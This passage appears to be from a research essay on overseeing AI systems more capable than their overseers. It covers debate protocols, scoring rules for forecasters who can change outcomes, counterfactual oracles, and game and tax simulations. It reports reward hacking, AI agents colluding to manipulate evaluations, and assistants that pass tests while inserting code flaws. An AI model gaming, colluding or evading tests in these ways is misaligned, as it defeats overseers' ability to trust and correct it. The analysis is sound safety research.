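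Bob also needs to be nearly as capable as Alice. In the proof, his estimates come from consulting Alice's strategy many times, which suits two copies of the same AI system better than a weak system facing a strong one. The bound on his work includes a factor of 128 if Alice divides each claim into two parts, but a factor of more than 10 billion if she divides it into ten.

According to a corrected version of the proof from July 2026, the original main theorem failed because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error.

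Debate also depends on at least one side having a reason to tell the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that this is realistic and look for ways to use a single prover instead. No method can do this for every calculation that consults human judgement, because if each judgement could change the result, the verifier would have to check them all. Their main solution is for calculations that tolerate a few errors. If at least 1% of the human judgements must be false to change the result, and the prover has changed it, a verifier who checks 300 judgements at random has about a 95% chance of finding a false one. A full protocol also has to stop the prover from changing its answers once it knows which judgements the verifier will check.

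Human verifiers make mistakes when they check claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for this with two limits for each round, one on how often the check passes a false claim and one on how often the person carries it out incorrectly. In the map test, the first limit is 50%. If the verifier also makes mistakes in 10% of the rounds, a liar could survive each round up to 60% of the time, and all 20 rounds up to about once in 27,000 attempts instead of once in a million. That is still good protection, but the calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If the verifier misreads every drawing in the same way, more rounds won't help.

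### Real judges

Recent experiments suggest that debate helps human judges, but not nearly enough to make them reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. They arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, the share of judges who chose the right one rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single copy argued for one answer and the judge could question it. Taking a weighted vote of several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

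Guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 57.6% is far from the near-certainty of an interactive proof. Results for AI judges were also mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges, so a few gains are not strong evidence that debate helps them.

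Manipulative rhetoric can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates in which one side sometimes used it. It moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. A debater can use the same trick in every round, so errors like these are not independent.

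Debate may be more useful for training AI systems than for settling individual questions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic, played by the same model, largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but preventing the later decline matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

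The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The limit fixed this, but it also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. A more capable critic might also find a weakness in the judge that is harder to block than its preference for length.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a comparison of four games in which a weaker system tried to oversee a stronger one. For a given capability gap, debate worked best, but oversight succeeded less often in all four games as the stronger system improved. In the map test, by contrast, a liar's chances stay the same however capable it becomes.

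### Questions the prover cannot prepare for

The map test has this advantage partly because the prover can't predict the coin. A lying prover that could see the coin, for example by bribing an assistant or hacking the verifier's computer, would pass every round. Simulated coin tosses could fail too, because software usually generates them from a short secret number. A prover with unlimited computing power could try every possible number until one reproduced the drawings it had already seen, then work out the remaining tosses. The test therefore needs real randomness to withstand an unbounded adversary, as the one-time pad does.

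The verifier can sometimes reveal its random choice once the prover has committed itself. In sum-check, the verifier reveals the number 7 only after the prover has sent its formula. A prover who knew the number earlier could choose a false line that crosses the true one at that point. Barnes and Christiano use a similar idea to stop debaters from changing what they meant by an ambiguous statement. They save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute, so it can't tailor its answers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) studies proofs in which the verifier can return the prover to an earlier point. Unlike a human witness, an AI system reset this way has no memory of the first conversation.

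Unpredictable questions are useful only if the checker can recognise a wrong answer. The verifier knows which map it redrew, can calculate *x* + *y* − *xy*, and can see that 15 isn't prime. A very long argument can be safe to rely on if it consists of steps like these and a false argument would contain either a flaw that is easy to locate or many flaws. A claim that a new law will make a country better off over fifty years may not break down into steps that anyone can check today. A judge who has to decide such a question on the overall impression the debaters make could be swayed by the persuasive tricks that Liu and colleagues tested, and a more capable debater will probably know better ones.

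## Paying a forecaster who knows more than the questioner and can change the outcome

Some claims that nobody can check today become easy to check later. If an expert says that a bank has a 30% chance of failing this year, a client may be unable to follow the reasoning, but will know by the end of the year whether the bank failed and can make the payment depend on that. With the right payment formula, an expert who knows far more than the client still does best by giving an honest probability, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event.

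### Why an honest probability pays best

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. A forecast of 0.7 brings a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, or 0.21 on average. A forecast of 0.5 would bring an average penalty of 0.25, and a forecast of 1 would bring 0.30.

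A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only if *p* equals *q*. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when *q* is 1/2. A forecaster cannot make the weather more predictable, so the only way to minimize the expected penalty is to report *q*.

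A scoring rule is proper if an honest report always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The distinction matters because a rule can be proper but useless. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a client who pays $5 whatever the forecast is.

The client never needs to know *q*, so a capability gap does no harm. It even helps, because an expert who knows whether it will rain can report 0 or 1 and expect no penalty. But as with Azar and Micali's payments for mathematical answers, the forecaster has to care more about the score than about any outside reward.

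### A forecast that can sink a bank

John McCarthy's 1956 analysis of payments to forecasters assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption. Researchers call a prediction performative if it affects what it predicts.

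Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will fail, and a high number leads depositors to withdraw their money. If the forecast is *p*, the chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

| Forecast | Chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 |

The only accurate forecast, 0.5, has the worst expected score. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are each wrong by 10 percentage points, but they score better because they make it much easier to predict whether the bank will survive. Both earn the same score, so the payment gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the bank's survival to its failure. A forecaster who had bet a dollar on the bank's failure would do best to announce that failure was certain.

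Paying for accuracy can reward a forecaster for making a disaster more likely. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which depositors react unevenly to forecasts of a bank run, so that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes it 94.6% likely. A forecast of 10% would have made a run exactly 10% likely, so the bank would probably have been spared.

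An AI system could learn to influence events through its forecasts without anyone intending it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) suggests that a system might compare possible forecasts by the score it expects from each, or that competition between forecasting systems might favour those that influence events.

### How inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be

Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public, as 0.5 does in the table. They prove that under every strictly proper rule, in some situations, a dishonest forecast has a better expected score than the only honest one. If forecasts affect events in a smooth but otherwise random way, a best-scoring forecast that gives every outcome some chance is almost never honest.

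The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the event. Suppose a yes-or-no forecast is graded by the Brier score, and raising it by 10 percentage points changes the true chance of the event by at most 2. The best-scoring forecast is then within 10 points of the true chance that results from it. The error reaches 10 points if, for example, a forecast of *p* makes the chance 0.7 + 0.2*p*. A forecast of 87.5% would be accurate, but a forecast of 100% scores best and makes the chance 90%. If the effect is 5 points for every 10, the error can reach 25 points. With still stronger effects, the largest possible error shrinks because the forecast comes closer to fulfilling itself.

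A forecaster can therefore have a large influence on the outcome even when its forecasts are only slightly wrong. In the first bank example, the best-scoring forecasts are 10 points from the chance they produce, but 50 points from the accurate forecast. A client who compared many such forecasts with later events would find the forecaster slightly overconfident, and might not notice that the forecasts were determining which banks survived.

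For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as the client likes, provided there is a known limit on the forecast's influence. But such a rule makes the stakes very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an expert with millions of dollars at stake when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near a half. They prove that any rule with a tight enough guarantee has this problem, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs scoring rules that discourage manipulation.

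With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can make the forecast's error as small as the client likes. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases, each with five possible outcomes, using the Brier score. The average error was about as large as overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7. Their simulated forecasts affected events in a simple, linear way, so this figure doesn't indicate how large the error would be in a real stock market or banking crisis.

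Another approach is to use a forecaster that treats its influence as fixed. Suppose it gives many similar banks a 90% chance of failing, and 82% of them fail. It lowers its next forecast to 82%, about 76% fail, and it keeps adjusting until it reaches 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to honest forecasts, and that a prediction market comes close if each trader has little influence. But a forecaster that planned ahead could score better by announcing 100% every time. The method therefore depends on limiting how the forecaster reasons, which a developer may be able to do but a client hiring an outside expert cannot.

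### Advice on decisions

A client who wants advice can ask what would happen under each option. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the client's choice, a forecast for a given option can't change what would happen under that option. However, the forecaster can influence which option the client chooses.

Hudson retells an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has a 25% chance, and the client will take whichever gets the higher forecast. If the adviser is honest, the client takes A, and the adviser's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the adviser claims that A has a 20% chance, the client takes B, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19 because B's outcome is easier to predict. The lie about A goes unpenalized because nobody finds out how A would have turned out. Othman and Sandholm proved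 in 2010 that a client with one adviser can't avoid this problem and still be sure of taking the best option, unless the payment depends on which outcomes the client prefers.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use markets for such advice. Each trader revises the current forecasts and earns money for improving them, and the organisation cancels the bets on options it doesn't take. Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecasts are a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a two-fifths chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's real chance is only one-third. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing, because the bets on solar are cancelled. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the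 worse investment, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that such a market can guarantee honest incentives only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If the company will never choose solar, two traders who disagree only about solar expect the same payment for any report, so no payment can make both honest. There are exceptions with a single adviser, but they are too rare to be of much use.

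A client can keep an adviser honest by giving every option at least a small chance of being taken and dividing each score by that chance. Suppose the client takes whichever of options A and B has the better forecast 99% of the time. It takes the other 1% of the time and then multiplies the score by 100. The adviser's expected score is the same as if the client had tried both options and scored both forecasts. An honest adviser expects a total penalty of about 0.44 whichever option the client favours, and falsely claiming that A has a 20% chance adds 0.09. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the less likely ones count for more.

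This method requires the client to sometimes act on bad options. A company might accept a 1% chance of building the wrong power plant, but a hospital can't give one patient in a hundred a drug that its adviser has called lethal. If the client reduces the chance to one in a million, it has to multiply the adviser's score by a million when it does take the option. The adviser must also believe that the client would act on a bad option if it were selected, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a promise to do so may not be credible. Hudson adds that training an AI system this way with very small chances would take enormous amounts of data.

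The client can avoid randomising by asking one adviser for a recommendation and offering a share of the profit. The adviser then wants the option with the highest expected profit, and the client can always take it. But the client has to specify what counts as a good outcome, which is much harder for a government than for a company that only wants profit. Even with a company, a very capable adviser might find ways to raise the reported profit instead of the actual profit. Hudson also warns that this kind of payment can fail if the outcome changes what the client wants or whether the client can report it honestly.

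### Answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose paying an AI forecaster only when nobody reads its answer. The forecaster is an oracle, meaning an AI system that can only answer questions. They deliberately assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape human control, and has at least one possible answer that would persuade its readers to release it.

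In a design called a counterfactual oracle, a random process occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the event and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is hidden and can't influence anyone, so it does best by honestly forecasting what will happen in that case.

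Suppose the bank has a 20% chance of failing if nobody sees a forecast. The oracle answers 20%, and when the newspaper prints this, the chance rises to 26%. The oracle has no incentive to push the bank either way, but its answer is wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same thing when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 after the network predicted 6. To be right when investors saw its forecast, the network would have had to predict 10.5. The network's error fell to zero only when nobody saw its forecasts.

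This is less of a problem for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that help them prevent the predicted harm. A counterfactual oracle can say that a dam will probably burst if nobody hears the warning, and it is not penalized when engineers repair the dam.

The design works only if the automatic scorer cannot be manipulated and the oracle cares only about its reward for the current question. Once an answer is hidden, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The oracle should also be unable to tell in advance which answers people will read. It gets no reward for those answers, so if it could recognise them, it could use them for any other purpose without losing any reward.

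Hiding answers also prevents people from using them. To find out whether a treatment works, doctors must sometimes try it without seeing the oracle's advice, or the automatic system will have nothing to score. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides answers only inside the model the system uses for planning, so people can read every answer. This works only if the system really does plan with that model.

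### Forecasters paid to beat one another

Hudson's solution is to hire at least two forecasters and pay each one their own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. Between options A and B above, the client takes whichever gets the highest forecast from anyone. Suppose both forecasters claim that A has a 20% chance. The client takes B, and neither forecaster gains anything over the other. If one of them instead gives A its true chance of 50%, the client takes A, and the honest forecaster expects to win 0.09 from the other. A forecaster who exaggerates B's chances to 60% will get B chosen, but can expect to lose about 0.12 to a rival who says 25%.

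A forecaster no longer gains by steering the client to a more predictable option, because doing so improves every forecaster's score equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the client takes the best option, without randomising, and has an honest forecast for it. Forecasts for the rejected options may still be wrong. Hudson also proves that any rule that has this guarantee and treats all forecasters, options and outcomes alike must make the payments add up to a constant. Such incentives are therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

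The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, so it doesn't cover one who knows something the others don't. It also requires the client to follow the decision rule when forecasts conflict, which in this version means believing the more optimistic forecast. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts also works if there are only two forecasters and the client's preferences are consistent in a standard sense.

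Collusion is a more serious problem when the forecasters have a goal of their own. Two forecasters who both want the client to take B can agree to say that A has a 20% chance, and neither is penalized, because they receive equal scores. Two copies of one AI system might do this without communicating. Each could gain by contradicting the other, but copies that reason identically may never do so.

The options also have to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about lunch at several restaurants without saying what they would order at each. A forecaster could predict that the professor won't enjoy the food, and the professor might then order something cheap and make the prediction come true.

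Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions, where training rewarded models for influencing the client's choice. Models trained on their own scores got better at predicting the outcomes of the actions the client took but worse at predicting outcomes overall, and the client's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and the client's results both kept improving. The two competing predictions came from the same model, so the simulation offers some evidence that copies of a model can compete when training treats them as rivals. It doesn't show what they would do if they could plan together.

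### How good AI forecasters are now

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments between AI systems and professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how far a team of professionals has led a team of the best AI bots.

| Tournament | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
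| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a 61% chance when the bots gave it 50%. A 0.26-point lead is equivalent to giving it 50.1%, which is effectively a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, also concluded in 2026 that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

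Most clients can therefore already consult an AI forecaster that knows more than they do, although it is not yet clearly better than the best human forecasters. These tournaments test what forecasters know but provide little evidence about whether they would try to steer outcomes. According to Metaculus, the spring questions covered topics such as Tesla's deliveries and petrol prices, which a bot's forecast would hardly affect, and the professionals' forecasts stayed private. The incentive to steer will probably matter more if many people rely on the same few systems, because each forecast will then have more influence.

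Some bot makers have already found a simpler exploit. Some Metaculus questions had whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, but were set up as if the answer could be any decimal. The bots put all their probability into narrow spikes at the whole numbers, which raised their scores without making the forecasts more informative. People had to draw their forecasts on a screen and couldn't easily do the same. When Metaculus finds such questions, it now converts them to a format that allows only whole numbers.

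AI systems are less reliable at conditional forecasts, the kind that decisions need. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

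Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. A party may win an election because the economy is already doing badly, so a forecast that the economy will be weak if the party wins can be right even if the victory does no harm. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to measure whether AI forecasters can distinguish a decision's effects from the conditions that led to it. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, which lets them score the forecasts for every option, including those a real client would never risk.

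## Rules tested by superhuman game players and simulated taxpayers

The *Freeciv* project uses a game to test forecasters, while other researchers use superhuman players to test the rules of a game. They build the stronger actor rather than imagine it, let it learn the rules by trial and error, and count the results.

### Chess with different rules

Top chess players draw many of their games and play many of their opening moves from memory. In 2011 Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, suggested fixing this with small changes to the rules. One of his ideas was to ban castling, a special move that moves the king to safety beside a rook, for the first ten moves (McGourty, 2020, *AlphaZero, Vladimir Kramnik and reinventing chess*). Learning how such a change would affect top-level chess would once have taken many strong players many years.

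Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, including Kramnik, tested variants of chess with DeepMind's AlphaZero in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). AlphaZero starts with only the rules and improves by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores the most promising continuations. The team trained a separate version from scratch for ordinary chess and for each of nine variants. Each version then played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. To avoid repeating the same game, the team chose each side's first ten moves partly at random, favouring those AlphaZero had searched most.

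The table gives White's average score, counting a win as 100% and a draw as 50%. A score of 54% means that in every 100 games White won eight more than it lost.

| Variant | Change to the rules | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo | Pawns can always move two squares | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| No castling | Players can never castle | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Stalemate = win | Leaving the opponent without a legal move wins | 53.0% | 51.1% |
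| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can also move two squares from the third rank | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary chess | None | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can also move one square sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% |
| No castling (10) | Players cannot castle in the first ten moves | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Pawn one square | Pawns can never move two squares | 51.6% | 50.3% |
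| Pawn-back | Pawns can also move one square back | 51.1% | 50.1% |

With only 1,000 games, differences of a few tenths of a point in the last column could be due to chance, but Torpedo clearly gives White a bigger advantage than ordinary chess does.

The first four variants in the table also produced fewer draws than ordinary chess. For each of them, a follow-up article, *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, estimates the probability of a truly lower draw rate at 99.9% or more in the fast games and 87% or more in the slow ones. Pawn one square and Pawn-back produced the most draws.

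Kramnik's original idea, to ban castling for the first ten moves, failed. AlphaZero usually waited out the ban by playing slowly, then castled, and McGourty reports that decisive games became rarer than in ordinary chess.

Stalemate, in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, normally counts as a draw. Some grandmasters have wanted to make it a win. This change reduced draws by 2.4% in the fast games and only 0.8% in the slow ones. The result surprised Kramnik too, because he had expected more decisive games. He reasoned that a player who can save a game by stalemate can usually save it another way.

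### What the results can show when nobody can explain the moves

A designer can count AlphaZero's wins, losses and draws without understanding its moves. In Pawn-sideways chess, for example, White scored 100% in a small, preliminary set of slow games that opened with the Chigorin Defence. Tomašev and colleagues found no quick tactical refutation of the opening, only a long-term advantage that AlphaZero turned into wins. A tournament organiser could still conclude that Black should avoid the opening.

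The frequencies are most useful when the designer varies the player's strength. With more thinking time, every variant produced more draws and a smaller advantage for White. The benefit of the stalemate rule also shrank, which suggests that the rule would matter even less to a stronger player. An effect that grew with thinking time would be a worse sign, because a more capable actor could probably exploit the rule further.

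In the slow games under the stalemate rule, 31% of decisive games ended in stalemate, but this figure is a misleading measure of the rule's importance. AlphaZero was trained only to win, so its training gave it no incentive to choose checkmate when stalemate would also win. The draw rate is a better guide because the training did reward a win more than a draw.

A designer can also check whether a new rule leaves players with too few reasonable choices. The team used the probabilities that AlphaZero's network gave to different moves to estimate that ordinary chess has about 2.6 trillion plausible ways to play the first ten moves on each side. Without castling there are about 1 trillion, so the game would still have plenty of variety. Pawn one square has about 80,000 trillion, even though it removes legal moves.

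These figures don't measure whether people would enjoy a variant. Kramnik's favourite was self-capture, which he called "simply an improved version of regular chess". He liked it for the beauty of its sacrifices, although White's score in the slow games was the same as in ordinary chess. McGourty doubted that professionals would want to learn a whole new body of opening theory, or that fans would want to learn new tactics.

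People may also play quite differently from AlphaZero. At the first no-castling tournament, in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of the games were decisive, whereas AlphaZero's most likely result was a draw even in Torpedo, the most decisive variant. The players in Chennai had little time and almost no experience of the variant, so the 89% doesn't show how much the rule contributed. In one game both players developed their pieces as they would in ordinary chess and left their kings in the centre too long. By AlphaZero's evaluation, White was winning at move 13 and Black was better at move 16. Tomašev and colleagues offered their results only as a first guess about human play, assuming that what is hard for AlphaZero to calculate may also be hard for people.

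### A tax system that learns along with its taxpayers

A tax system is harder to test than chess, which has fixed rules and a clear winner. People change how they work when taxes change, and they disagree about what taxes are for. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, built a small simulated economy in which both the taxpayers and the government learned.

Four or ten simulated workers moved around a grid, gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for money. Some earned more per house than others. Each worker learned to maximise a score that rose with income after tax and fell with the amount of work. Extra money raised the score less for richer workers. Each simulation lasted ten tax years, and a planner set the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each year. The government shared the revenue equally among the workers. The planner could see the workers'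 trades but not their skills.

The planner's goal was either an average of the workers' scores, weighted toward those with low incomes, or total production multiplied by a measure of equality. Under the second goal, an economy that produces 80 with an equality of 0.7 scores 56, while one that produces 100 with an equality of 0.5 scores 50.

Training the workers and the planner at once was difficult. Workers who had not yet learned to earn a living could lose so much to taxes and effort that they stopped working, which taught the planner nothing useful. The researchers therefore introduced the penalty for effort gradually, then taxes. They set the early tax rates almost at random, so that the workers experienced many tax schedules before the planner started to optimise.

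The researchers compared the planner's taxes with no taxes, with a simplified US federal schedule, and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula calculates the best rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly incomes respond to tax. It assumes that everyone makes a single decision and that no worker's choice affects another's income. In a simple economy where both assumptions held, the planner learned almost the same rates as the formula.

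In the larger economy it did better. The table shows its improvement over the Saez formula in the main version of the map.

| Planner's goal | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' scores, weighted towards low incomes | 8% | 2% |
| Production times equality | 12% | 8.6% |

The comparison was fair to the formula, because the researchers tried many estimates of how strongly incomes respond to tax and used the one that worked best. The formula's weakness was that it ignored trade. A higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins applied directly only to the most skilled builder, but it also made the two least skilled workers poorer, because the builder bought less wood and stone and the price fell.

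### How the workers avoided tax

High earners learned to move income from one year to another, which the planner's tax schedule for four workers encouraged. On average, its rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and lower in the brackets on either side. Suppose one schedule takes 40% of income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% of everything else, while another takes 20% of income up to 160 coins and 40% above that. A worker earns 320 coins over two years.

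| Schedule | Tax on 160 coins each year | Tax on 40 coins, then 280 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate in the middle | 104 | 68 |
| Highest rate at the top | 64 | 88 |

The worker saves 36 coins under the first schedule by working little in one year and a lot in the next. The same timing costs the worker 24 coins under the second. This fits Zheng and colleagues' observation that no worker timed income this way under the US-style schedule, in which rates rise with income.

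The planner's schedule did better than the US-style schedule on both of the planner's goals, even though the workers gamed it. A designer who wanted only to eliminate tax avoidance would have chosen the US-style schedule. An exploit may be worth tolerating if closing it would do more harm than the exploit itself.

The researchers said they could give no intuitive explanation of the learned schedules. To check whether the schedules were accidents, they repeated the training with different random starts. Runs in the same economy produced similar schedules, so the results were probably not flukes. Different economies produced quite different schedules, so a schedule learned in one economy may be wrong for another.

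The ranking of tax systems also depends on the goal. The Saez formula always beat the US-style schedule on the weighted scores but often lost to it on production multiplied by equality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the planner's advantage depends on workers being unable to respond in ways the model leaves out. The simulated workers could not emigrate, form a company or hide income, although other simulations have included evasion and audits. Zheng and colleagues said nobody should apply their conclusions to the real world.

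The 2025 paper *Deep mechanism design*, which discusses planners that learn to encourage cooperation, points out that sharing a resource such as a fishery often has several equilibria. Everyone may limit their catch, or everyone may overfish, and either pattern can sustain itself. A rule that works with one trained population may therefore fail with another that has different habits, so the designer needs to train many populations.

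### Institutions written as software

More recent proposals replace the simulated workers with AI agents that do real tasks. In human societies, an institution's rules usually vary along with its members, resources and history, so it is hard to tell which of them affected the outcome. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* proposes giving matched groups of AI agents the same models, tasks and resources and changing only the rules.

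The main example in Petter Törnberg's proposal is a scientific journal for AI agents. One group might have to review other agents' papers before submitting its own, while another reviews only if it wants to. Researchers could plant known errors in some papers, count how many each group catches, and watch for superficial reviews and agents that trade favours. They would measure what the agents achieve separately from whether they stay within the limits people have set, because a rule could improve one and damage the other. Törnberg runs such a journal, MoltJournal, with machine-readable rules and a public record of every decision, but the paper doesn't yet report any experiments comparing rules.

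Gurney and Morstatter, whose simulation of copied planners was described earlier, want to search for institutions that no human society has tried. They say the outcome under an institution depends on its rules, its members' abilities, goals and ways of deciding, and chance. On this view, rules that are safe for one population may fail for another with the same abilities but different goals, so testers have to report which population they used.

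Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose setting out rules as a "governance graph", a public map of the statuses an agent can have and what moves it from one to another. In a simple version, an agent is active, under warning or suspended. A violation moves it one step towards suspension, and a period of good behaviour makes it active again. The penalty for breaking a rule must be larger than anything the agent could gain from breaking it, so that even an agent with bad goals does best by complying.

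A stronger actor would look for the gaps in that argument. It assumes that every violation leads to a penalty. If the monitors catch only one violation in four, the penalty for a violation worth 10 has to exceed 40. Pierucci and colleagues also prove only that complying is a Nash equilibrium, which doesn't rule out that a group could gain by breaking the rules together, although they argue that designers need to verify a graph only once, however many agents join.

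Researchers have tested governance graphs against collusion in simulated markets, and they suggest a systematic search for loopholes as future research. One kind of loophole is a cycle that lets an agent break a rule repeatedly without penalty. For example, if a warning has no consequences and lapses after ten days of good behaviour, an agent can break the rule once every ten days indefinitely and never face suspension. The researchers also mention standings in which nobody watches the agent closely enough, and agents that stay just below the level that triggers a penalty. A program could find every penalty-free cycle in a small graph, because the graph has only a few standings and moves. Finding out what the monitors miss is harder, because the graph doesn't contain that information.

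### When the simulation is wrong or the player is weak

An actor that learns by trial and error will use anything that raises its score, including mistakes in the simulation. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot hand trained on people's ratings of its attempts to grasp an object. It learned to look as if it were grasping the object, because the raters couldn't tell the difference.

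Chess largely avoids this problem because the simulated game is the real game, so a move that wins for AlphaZero wins on any board. An exploit found in a simulated economy of wood, stone and houses may not work in a real one, so the designer should check whether the real rules permit the same steps. The income-shifting trick passes part of this check. Its arithmetic works under any schedule that taxes some middle incomes more heavily than high ones, but a nurse on a fixed salary can't earn seven times as much next year as this year.

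The opposite problem is an actor that misses exploits because it hasn't learned well enough. Tomašev and colleagues could not independently measure how strong AlphaZero was at each variant. They assumed it was about equally good at all of them because the rule changes were small and the training was the same. In the simulated economy, the planner failed to improve if it started learning too soon, partly because the workers were still making poor choices. A tax schedule could then look safe only because the workers hadn't yet learned to avoid the tax.

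### Actors that know they are being tested

AlphaZero had no stake in which version of chess people adopted. A more general AI agent might care what happens after the test, and so might behave in whatever way gets the result it wants. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* reports that in July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations coordinated to manipulate those evaluations.

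An actor doesn't need to be especially intelligent to defeat a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less until it was over. Kovařík and colleagues work out how useful a test is against an AI system that reasons about the test. In one example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and, if it sees no violation, uses the assistant 10,000 times. Before the tests, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that its goal is to insert security flaws into the code. The table compares three kinds of misaligned assistant.

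| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing every test | Chance that an assistant which passes is misaligned | Average flaws if used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at random 1% of the time | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Plans ahead but can't tell tests from real use | 37% | 27% | 10 |
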